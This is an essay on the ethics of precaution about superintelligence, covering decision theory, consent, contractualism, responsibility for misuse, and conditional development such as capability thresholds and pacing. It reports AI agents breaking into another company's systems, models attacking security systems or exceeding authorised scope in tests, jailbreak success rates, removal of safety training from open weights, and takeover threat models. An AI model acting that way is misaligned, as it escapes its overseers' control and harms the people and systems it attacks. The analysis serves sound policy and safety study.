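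The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that advocates of precaution generally require a possible harm to be at least minimally plausible, which one of them calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Loss of control over superintelligence seems to meet a modest standard, because people can describe how it might happen, and frontier models have already violated instructions in tests and broken into real companies' systems. These incidents are evidence that such models can get round the limits their developers set, but they do not come close to showing that a later model could kill everyone. A stricter standard would exclude more far-fetched scenarios, but it might also exclude a real danger that people can observe only once.

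### Ignoring probability

The economist John Harsanyi argued against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He imagined a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago. The new job starts the next day, so he would have to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, he should stay in New York, because death is worse than a dull job. Harsanyi added that someone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street.

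Gardiner's conditions exclude this case, because airlines' accident rates are known and the New Yorker cares about the better job. But the conditions don't remove the problem entirely. Suppose experts disagree about the chance that an experiment will destroy the world, but all put it between 1 in a trillion and 1 in a billion. Even without a precise probability, it would be odd to treat this experiment like one whose chance of destroying the world is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. Gardiner could say that the smaller danger isn't realistic, but then he would be using probability again, as a cut-off.

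Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a less drastic way of being cautious. Under her approach, people consider every outcome but give worse ones more than their share of weight. For a choice between a good outcome with probability p and a bad one, the value is

REU = u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)]

REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility, u for how good an outcome is, and r for the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, REU is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so a 90 per cent chance of success gets a weight of 81 per cent.

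Suppose that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything of value and otherwise makes the world 15 per cent better. If the present world is worth 100, building superintelligence has an expected value of 0.9 × 115 = 103.5, so it is better than not building it. The cautious person values it at only 0.9² × 115, or about 93, and refuses. If success would make the world 25 per cent better, she would value it at just over 101 and go ahead. In the four-outcome example, the same attitude would lower the highest acceptable chance of extinction from about 0.06 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

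Buchak argues that when people choose for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know, they should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. This supports strict policies that still weigh the benefits, but it gives much less support to refusing regardless of the benefits. With Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years, even the cautious person in the example would accept a risk of up to 83 per cent.

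Her approach also changes the reason for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes being cautious because probabilities are unknown from being cautious because bad outcomes deserve extra attention, and argues that the second reason is the better foundation. On this view, the case for precaution does not depend on ignorance of the probabilities, so better estimates of AI risk would not remove it.

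### Refusing is risky too

In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein grants that precaution can be sensible, like buying a smoke alarm for a fire that will probably never happen. He objects to the strong precautionary principle, which forbids any action that risks serious harm, because refusing an option carries risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. The strong principle would therefore forbid both using nuclear power and giving it up, so it offers no guidance.

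This is a strong objection to a literal reading of Wingspread. It is weaker against a principle that applies only to existential catastrophe, because deaths from slower medical progress, however numerous, would not end humanity. Sunstein himself defended a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" in *Laws of Fear* (2005), for potentially catastrophic risks that nobody can assign probabilities to. But the objection applies again if refusing could also lead to extinction.

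Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) answers Sunstein by requiring precaution to be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. Precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends a measure doesn't also forbid it. It is efficient if people choose the least costly of the consistent measures. To apply the principle, people set a safety target and then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

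A ban on superintelligence might aim to prevent human extinction. But if a merely conceivable route to extinction is enough to justify a ban, the same standard rules out the ban itself, because a war over its enforcement could conceivably kill everyone. The case for a ban therefore needs a stricter standard of evidence, one that the danger from superintelligence meets and the danger from the ban does not. Whether such a standard exists depends partly on how governments would enforce the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military strikes on illegal data centres as a last resort, which makes the risk of war harder to dismiss than if inspectors only monitored chips.

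Efficiency is an equally serious hurdle for a ban. If testing and containment would meet the safety target, a ban would be excessive. Steel's approach therefore supports a ban only if no less drastic measure would be enough. MIRI's researchers make this claim when they say that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely.

Steel also argues from history that people err more often by acting too late than too early. When he examined supposed examples of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often imposed no regulation. Where they had, the rules were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This is good evidence against the belief that regulators constantly overreact. It is less relevant to banning superintelligence, because a ban would do far more harm than a label if the technology turned out to be safe.

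### When nothing comes afterwards

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues would reserve the principle for what they call ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. Crossing a road may kill a pedestrian but doesn't threaten humanity, so their principle doesn't forbid it. They think ordinary risk management is enough for small-scale nuclear power because an accident would be local, but they would apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, which might spread.

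Ruin differs in kind from other harm because people can't make up for it later. Small chances of it also accumulate if people keep taking them. If each gamble has a probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n gambles is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each new superintelligence had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. Every developer could truthfully call its own launch 98 per cent safe, but humanity would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 launches.

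The argument is less decisive if the gamble happens only once. A first superintelligence might make later ones safe, so the 2 per cent risk wouldn't accumulate. Refusing would also leave humanity exposed to other dangers. If those carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year, and superintelligence would remove them all at a one-off risk of 5 per cent, building it would improve the chance of surviving any period longer than about 51 years. Nobody knows whether it would remove such dangers or add to them.

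The principle also can't settle whether modified crops threaten global ruin, which many biologists deny. If a remote possibility of ruin is enough to justify refusal, a tiny probability decides everything, which is the same fanaticism that is a problem for expected value. Otherwise, people still need to judge how likely ruin is.

### The demand for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because developers grow AI systems by training them, they can't choose precisely what goals the systems end up with. They think a superintelligence with even slightly different goals from ours would take the resources it needed and kill us, possibly as a side effect. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure here to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which nobody can retrieve for repairs. They conclude that everyone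 will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and that governments should ban it worldwide and monitor the chips that could train it.

People can support a ban without being so certain. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have signed. The statement, reproduced in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Signatories don't have to agree on a probability of disaster, because the burden of proof falls on those who want to build, as it does in the Wingspread Statement.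 *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports the organisers' own polling, in which 64 per cent of people agreed with this position and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Two of the AI company employees who endorsed it gave different reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Unlike Scholz's reason, this one would hold even if the good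 outcome were more likely.

The calls became more prominent after Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Later that month Sanders asked whether, if leading scientists feared that AI could escape human control, people shouldn't do everything in their power to prevent it. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* covers a speech in which he made an openly precautionary argument, granting that the experts' fears might all be misplaced but wanting Congress to act anyway. He plans to bring the bill back in January.

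### What exactly people would refuse

The most sweeping option is to refuse a whole technology, as many countries have done with asbestos, for which builders had substitutes. None of these proposals would ban AI entirely, and Sanders himself acknowledges its value in medicine and research.

Refusing to develop one level of a technology preserves more of its benefits than refusing all of it, but requires defining that level. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. A model that matched but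 did not exceed human performance at many kinds of office work could be illegal under the summary's wording but not the press release's. The narrower wording would allow more useful systems, but also more systems that developers could quickly turn into something dangerous.

Refusing for now leaves the final decision open. Economists give a reason for waiting that doesn't depend on fear of the worst case. If people expect to learn more and one of their options is irreversible, the reversible option has extra value because it lets them use what they learn. People who leave a rainforest standing can still log it next year, but they can't restore it after logging it. Similarly, people who wait to build superintelligence can build it later, though those who die in the meantime will not benefit.

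The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause less advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and reviews in place. Developers would then need permits, based on a threshold the department could adjust, according to The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison*. AP reports that Irreplaceable, a campaign group modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, wants to halt all frontier development so that Congress has time to write good laws. The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit less than Irreplaceable's campaign, and its prohibition could end, unlike the bill's ban.

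But its requirement of scientific consensus may be very hard to meet. If Bostrom is right that much of the safety work requires studying a real superintelligence, scientists might never reach the consensus that would let anyone build one.

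## Consent and responsibility for risks imposed on others

The other condition in the Statement on Superintelligence, strong public support, concerns who makes the decision rather than how well the decision is likely to turn out. A surgeon who is sure an operation will help still has to ask for the patient's consent. Some people think a company that risks everyone's lives has a similar duty, however good the odds.

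Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to open. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the chance that GPT-5 would cause a catastrophe, and far more was at stake. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman had asked almost nobody. Häggström thinks all three differences gave Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver had.

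The taxi case doesn't isolate consent, because the jump isn't worth the risk anyway. Someone with 40 years left to live who takes a 1 per cent chance of death loses nearly five months of life expectancy. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and has a 10 per cent chance of dying if the taxi waits, but jumping would get her to hospital in time. Jumping then lowers the expected number of deaths among the four people in the car from 0.1 to 0.04. A driver who jumped without asking would still have made a decision that belonged partly to his passengers.

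The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. His own is 2 per cent, and Häggström reports that Aaronson treats the figure as a matter of individual judgement. But a developer who exposes Aaronson to a 2 per cent risk of extinction also exposes everyone else to it, including people who would accept far less.

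### Whose agreement would count

A patient can avoid a medical treatment by refusing it, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence in this way. Häggström takes the resulting dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving every person a veto would make large projects impossible, but without a veto people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to speak of informed consent.

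Häggström asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks companies would need this consent even if they avoided catastrophe, because success would disrupt every kind of work and transform society. *Full speed ahead!* suggests a minimum standard of consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

This standard could authorise a project as well as block it, which is an advantage over a universal veto. But if 60 per cent of eight billion people agreed, 3.2 billion would still face a risk they had not accepted. Majorities often impose decisions on minorities, but most democracies limit what they may impose, and those limits could plausibly cover a risk of death. There is also no world electorate, and an American election about AI would consult only about 4 per cent of humanity.

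### A fair system of shared risks

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from the individual instead of the majority. He proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others' actions, and asks what can override that right.

Hansson uses an example to show why he doesn't judge risks by total benefits alone. Gas is leaking inside a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if they send him and ten if they release the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Much of this objection would disappear if he volunteered.

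Hansson reaches his rule by correcting a series of simpler ones. A rule that allows any risk outweighed by a greater benefit would let a factory poison its neighbours to enrich people elsewhere. A rule that requires the benefit to go to the person at risk would forbid strangers to drive in a woman's town, since their journeys don't benefit her. Allowing people to exchange risks solves this problem, since she accepts the danger from their driving and they accept the danger from hers. The risks needn't be of the same kind. She may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while its customers live near one that supplies her.

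Such a system could still be unjust if one class of workers did all the dangerous jobs and were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore allows people to impose a risk on someone only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

Under his rule, a developer must explain why a particular person, such as a subsistence farmer without electricity, should bear the risk. Showing that AI will do more good than harm overall is not enough. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends identifying who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, since some combinations of these roles are ethically troubling. The head of an AI company has all three roles, while the farmer bears the same risk of extinction but has no say and may never receive the benefits.

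The rule wouldn't necessarily forbid superintelligence. If its owners had to share new medicines with the farmer, the arrangement might be fair and give her a much longer life expectancy. But Hansson doesn't specify how to compare her chance of a longer life with her chance of being killed, and he calls the rule preliminary. The rule also works best for risks that people exchange repeatedly, because someone who loses from one exchange can gain from another, whereas extinction would end the whole system of exchanges.

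### Prospects beforehand or fate afterwards

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is a way to compare what different people stand to lose. Under this theory, an action is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and small complaints can't be added together to outweigh a large one. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains that nobody may therefore kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort.

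Contractualists disagree about how to apply their theory to risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out the dispute using an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless doctors give them one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
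| 2 | Each child has a 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise recovers fully | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 known children die and the rest recover fully | Certain death | Death |

Frick chooses Vaccine 2 because he judges people's prospects beforehand, a view called ex ante contractualism. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for Vaccine 1. Doctors could tell every family that they had done what was best for its child. Ex post contractualists look at how people can be expected to fare afterwards, and they choose Vaccine 1. Vaccine 2 will almost certainly kill at least one child, whose complaint will be stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg.

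Rüger objects to Frick's view with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. A bystander must choose whether the villain shoots at the weak box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, leaving those hostages disfigured, with lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If the bystander can see who is in the weak box, contractualism requires sparing that hostage. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. The expected value for each hostage is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others, so ex ante contractualism favours letting the one hostage die. Rüger can't see why painting the glass should change whether the bystander lets someone die, and it does seem a poor reason.

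Ex post contractualism, which judges a risk by the harm people end up suffering, has a different drawback, because it could forbid air travel. Suppose that ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and that each has a one in a million chance of being seriously injured by falling debris during their lifetime. About ten of them will be hurt, and their complaints are stronger than those of passengers who would have to stay at home. Endörfer would require compensation. He argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why an injured farmer deserves compensation for his lost arm, since they count only the tiny risk he faced beforehand. He also thinks that ex post contractualism forbids less than its critics assume, even where compensation isn't feasible. For AI, compensation would cover only the milder harms. A company could compensate a victim of fraud, but human extinction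 would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

Ex post contractualism may also discount the risk that AI kills everyone more heavily than the risk that it kills a few people. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. Suppose a model gives each of eight billion people a separate one in a billion chance of being killed. Somebody will almost certainly die, so the victim's complaint counts in full. Now suppose another model has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone at once and a 90 per cent chance of killing nobody. Extinction is then not foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, and he accepts that contractualists might discount such a harm. Ex ante contractualism is stricter here, because every person faces a 10 per cent chance of death and would need a very large benefit in return.

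### Strangers on the road and patients who cannot wait

The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people endanger strangers every day without asking them, for example by driving to work or by talking to someone they might infect with flu. He concludes that putting others at risk can't be wrong in itself, and that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has accepted that only consequences matter.

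Hansson's rule answers the point about driving. Drivers endanger one another under shared rules, and most people gain from being able to travel, whereas AI companies currently impose risks on billions of people who have no comparable arrangement with them. Decker's conclusion about numbers doesn't follow either, because someone can think that the size of a risk matters and so does who bears it, who gains from it and who agreed to it.

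The legal scholar Barbara Fried raises a related objection to contractualism in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015). She argues that many contractualist principles in effect add up harms and benefits, and that the rest would forbid all action if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct. This is a serious problem for a theory that claims to avoid adding up harms and benefits. It is less damaging to the view that consent and fairness limit what people may do for the sake of a better total.

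Another objection is that people who die waiting for a cure didn't consent to the delay. A defender of delay could reply that disease kills them, whereas a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived. But a government that bans a technology fails to rescue patients and also stops others from trying. The defender therefore also needs to distinguish risks that patients take themselves from risks they impose on others. A dying patient has a strong claim to try an experimental drug that endangers only herself, but a much weaker one if the drug might also kill her neighbours.

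Contractualists can count complaints both from people a technology would put at risk and from people who would lose its benefits under a ban. Suppose, using invented figures, that a technology would add five years to every life unless it killed everyone at once. A 20-year-old has 60 years left and an 80-year-old has eight. With a 10 per cent risk of extinction, launching the technology would cost the younger person an expected 1.5 years and give the older person 3.7. Measured in years, the older person's complaint against a ban is stronger than the younger person's complaint against a launch. With a 20 per cent risk, the younger person would lose an expected eight years and the older person would gain only 2.4, so the younger person's complaint is stronger.

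### What polls can show

Decker believes people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, whereas Häggström expects them to refuse. Neither cites survey data on this choice.

Häggström says that polls suggest a "silent majority", at least in the West, for slowing the race towards superintelligence. Polling by the organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence supports this, but they were campaigning for the position they asked about. People's agreement with that position also doesn't show what they would want if scientists could reduce the danger but not remove it.

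To test the disagreement between Decker and Häggström, a survey would have to state both a chance of extinction and a benefit, and vary them. It might describe the same choice to some people as a chance to live for centuries and to others as a chance of dying in an AI disaster. If the answers changed greatly with the wording, they would be weak evidence of what people would decide after careful thought. The sample would also have to extend well beyond the West, because Häggström's standard is a world majority.

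Even a perfect survey would measure opinion, not consent. Someone who tells a pollster she favours organ donation has not agreed to donate a kidney. Surveys are better at showing that consent is missing. If most people oppose a project, its developer can't claim that they have silently accepted it.

### Answering for what other people do

When someone misuses a technology, the harm comes from a person whom the developer may never have met. Suzanne Uniacke, writing in Rappert and Selgelid, asks whether the doctrine of double effect can help with such cases. The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to explain how killing an attacker in self-defence could be permissible even though he thought private people must never kill intentionally. It allows someone to cause a harm that would be wrong to intend if four conditions hold:

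- The action is good, or at least not wrong in itself.
- The person doesn't intend the harm.
- The good result doesn't come about by means of the harm.
- The good result is important enough to make up for the harm.

In Uniacke's example, a driver whose brakes fail may swerve away from a group of children even if she foresees hitting a pedestrian, because hitting him is not part of her plan. She must still avoid hitting him if she can, for instance by sounding her horn. However, she may not use an innocent person as a human shield to save the children, because her plan would then depend on harming that person.

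Misuse differs from Uniacke's driving case because the harm is less certain and depends on somebody else's choice. Uniacke still holds people responsible for a harm that someone else does if they provided the means or opportunity and could reasonably have foreseen it. A bartender, for example, can foresee that some customer will eventually drive home drunk. Uniacke thinks people in this position have a stronger duty to prevent the harm than a bystander does.

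In the same book, Seumas Miller defends a more direct rule, the "no means to harm" principle, under which people should not foreseeably give others the means to do great harm if those others would do it given the chance. The rule has exceptions, such as governments giving guns to the police. Miller applies it to the mousepox and bird flu experiments, where the scientists meant well but may have helped someone make a weapon.

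A developer may share responsibility for an attack even if the attacker freely chose to carry it out. Douglas considers a version of the argument that this choice makes the attack entirely the attacker's fault. On this version, a scientist whose work leads to biological warfare would be at most an accomplice, but an accomplice is still partly to blame. Miller accepts that a later person's choice can reduce the scientist's responsibility, though not necessarily to nothing. He thinks the responsibility may disappear if the harm was unlikely and far in the future and many other people's choices came in between.

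Sharing the work among many people doesn't always reduce each person's responsibility much. Miller notes that if five men each stab a sixth once and he dies, each is fully responsible for the death, even if no single wound was enough to kill him. But Miller thinks someone who made a tiny contribution to a vast project, such as mapping the human genome, may bear very little responsibility. An executive who approved a language model's release despite a warning is closer to the first case, and an engineer who improved its grammar is closer to the second.

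### A laboratory with a capable model

Suppose a company has built a model that helps researchers design vaccines. The company's tests show that the model could also guide a trained amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The company can publish the model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and sell access.

Double effect doesn't immediately rule out either option. Releasing a model isn't wrong in itself, the company doesn't want an attack, and the vaccines don't depend on one. The remaining question is whether the vaccines are important enough to justify the danger, and both are hard to estimate. The duty to avoid the harm where possible gives clearer guidance. If vaccine researchers can do most of their work through the company's servers, where staff can check users and cut off access, publishing the weights is hard to justify. That might change if many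 researchers needed to alter the model themselves or lived in countries the company doesn't serve.

Miller's principle also counts against open weights. Governments choose, train and supervise the police officers they arm, but the company would know almost nothing about the people who downloaded its model. Selling access to laboratories whose identity it has checked is closer to arming the police. The principle has less force if the model's instructions are already in a textbook, because the model then adds little to what an attacker can do. The principle doesn't cover petty fraud, because the harm isn't great, but under Uniacke's account the company would still have to act against fraud it could foresee.

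The attacker's free choice is a weak excuse for this company because its own tests revealed the danger. Skipping the tests wouldn't have excused the company either, since Uniacke asks what people could reasonably have foreseen, not what they actually knew. The company might also argue that a rival would have released a similar model anyway, but that excuse depends on the claim being true.

If the model itself escapes control, the company can still say it didn't intend the harm, but it can't blame a later wrongdoer, because no other person chose to do what the model did.

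## The case for developing under conditions

The arguments for speed, refusal and consent are mostly about whether people should accept a given level of danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models. He therefore asks how to build AI as well as whether to, and he objects that people sometimes talk as if building it were a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

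Supporters of this middle position would develop a dangerous technology but change the order in which its parts arrive, the speed of progress and the terms of use. Their position depends on the factual claim that such changes can make the danger small enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Dario Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

### Learning while change is still cheap

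In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling a new technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

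Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies they can correct cheaply, to keep alternatives available and to watch for mistakes. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

AI fits both halves of the dilemma. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, but businesses now depend on them, and political institutions move slowly, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A law can also be out of date by the time it passes. Lawfare warns that the definitions of AI in state and federal bills may not cover future models.

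Whether it is worth delaying an irreversible step depends on how much people are likely to learn in the meantime. In an example with invented figures, a technology has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, with benefits worth 10, and a 5 per cent chance of causing permanent harm worth 100. A year's trial would reduce the benefits by a tenth.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 |
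| Wait for a trial that would reveal any danger | 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 |
| Wait for a trial with a 50% chance of revealing a danger | 0.95 × 9 − 0.025 × 100 = 6.05 |
| Wait for a trial that reveals nothing | 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55 |

Waiting is better than launching now if the trial has at least a 19 per cent chance of exposing a real danger. But if people could withdraw a dangerous product after a year, when it had done only a tenth of the harm, launching now would be worth 9 and would be the best choice.

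In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that makes many sectors of the economy grow faster but may turn out to be disastrous. Society learns about the danger over time, and the best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as the evidence becomes reassuring. If the harm would grow along with the technology's productivity, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all the harm adopt it too quickly, and a single rule for every sector generally isn't enough to correct this.

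Their approach suits harms that appear early. A year without a wave of AI-assisted fraud is good evidence about the risk of fraud, but much weaker evidence about a system that might behave well only until it is powerful enough to resist correction.

### Building the protection first

People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Bostrom proposed that societies try to delay dangerous technologies and hasten protective ones, which he called differential technological development. *Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, develops the idea and distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies, such as methods of controlling AI systems, make a dangerous technology itself less harmful. Defensive technologies, such as a vaccine that works against many viruses, limit the damage a dangerous technology can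 do. Substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal-fired power stations, provide similar benefits with less risk.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in five years and a complete defence against it in ten, and that each undefended year carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The total risk over the five undefended years is about 9.6 per cent. If a government brings the defence forward by three years, the risk falls to about 4 per cent. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years reduces the risk by the same amount, but it also delays whatever good the technology does. Funding the defence is therefore easier to justify than a ban, and it can win support from people on both sides of the debate over a ban.

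Protective research, such as work on vaccines, is often dual use as well. AI safety research has a similar problem, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a more useful product. Funders can avoid some of these problems by supporting defences that have little offensive use, such as better ventilation against airborne disease.

### Thresholds and restricted access

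AI companies also attach conditions to particular models. A capability threshold is a level of performance at which a model requires stricter safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

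A model counts as Critical for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI first applied the Critical level to its model GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted before it had proof that the model had these capabilities, as precaution recommends.

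OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider slowdown after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. New monitoring software examines a model's internal activity as it works and should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run them.

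On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100 per cent on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks, but the company worried that the model had already seen some of the material, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test Astra also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI had already restarted its large training run on 28 August under new security requirements.

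OpenAI decided to release Astra but to limit its advanced hacking functions, first to a small group of testers and later to more people who defend computer systems. This applies Sandbrink's principle within a single product, since defenders get time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

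OpenAI's evidence that the safeguards work is encouraging but limited. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once, though OpenAI has other defences. In a simulation based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI designed that simulation itself, around one known kind of failure.

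Good results for one model may also not carry over to its successor. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence that a company's conditions can stop it from releasing a product it wants to sell. It is also a reason to test each new model.

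### Weights that nobody can recall

Almost all of OpenAI's safeguards work only while Astra stays on computers the company controls. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without the filters or monitoring.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve this, because users can retrain it to comply. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* (2023) that they had removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The developer can publish a safer version later, but people who want the old one will keep it.

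It is therefore valuable to learn what a model can do before publishing its weights, because publication is irreversible. OpenAI could not at first rule out that Astra had Critical capabilities, and it took more than three weeks of testing to conclude that it did. If OpenAI had published the weights before that testing, it could not have acted on the result. Theft of the weights has the same effect, so Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, UA.News reports.

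Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patients' records to another company, and they let independent researchers examine how the model works. These advantages are a good argument for publishing models whose dangers people understand and can defend against. They are a weaker argument for publishing a new frontier model immediately, since its developer can restrict access first and publish the weights later, but can't restrict access after publishing them.

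### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

Thresholds apply to one model at a time. In his September essay, Amodei argued that the whole industry should also improve its models more slowly, which he calls pacing. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the July break-in, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines.

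Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to check that they have done so. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, as banks sometimes do with resident supervisors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
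- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

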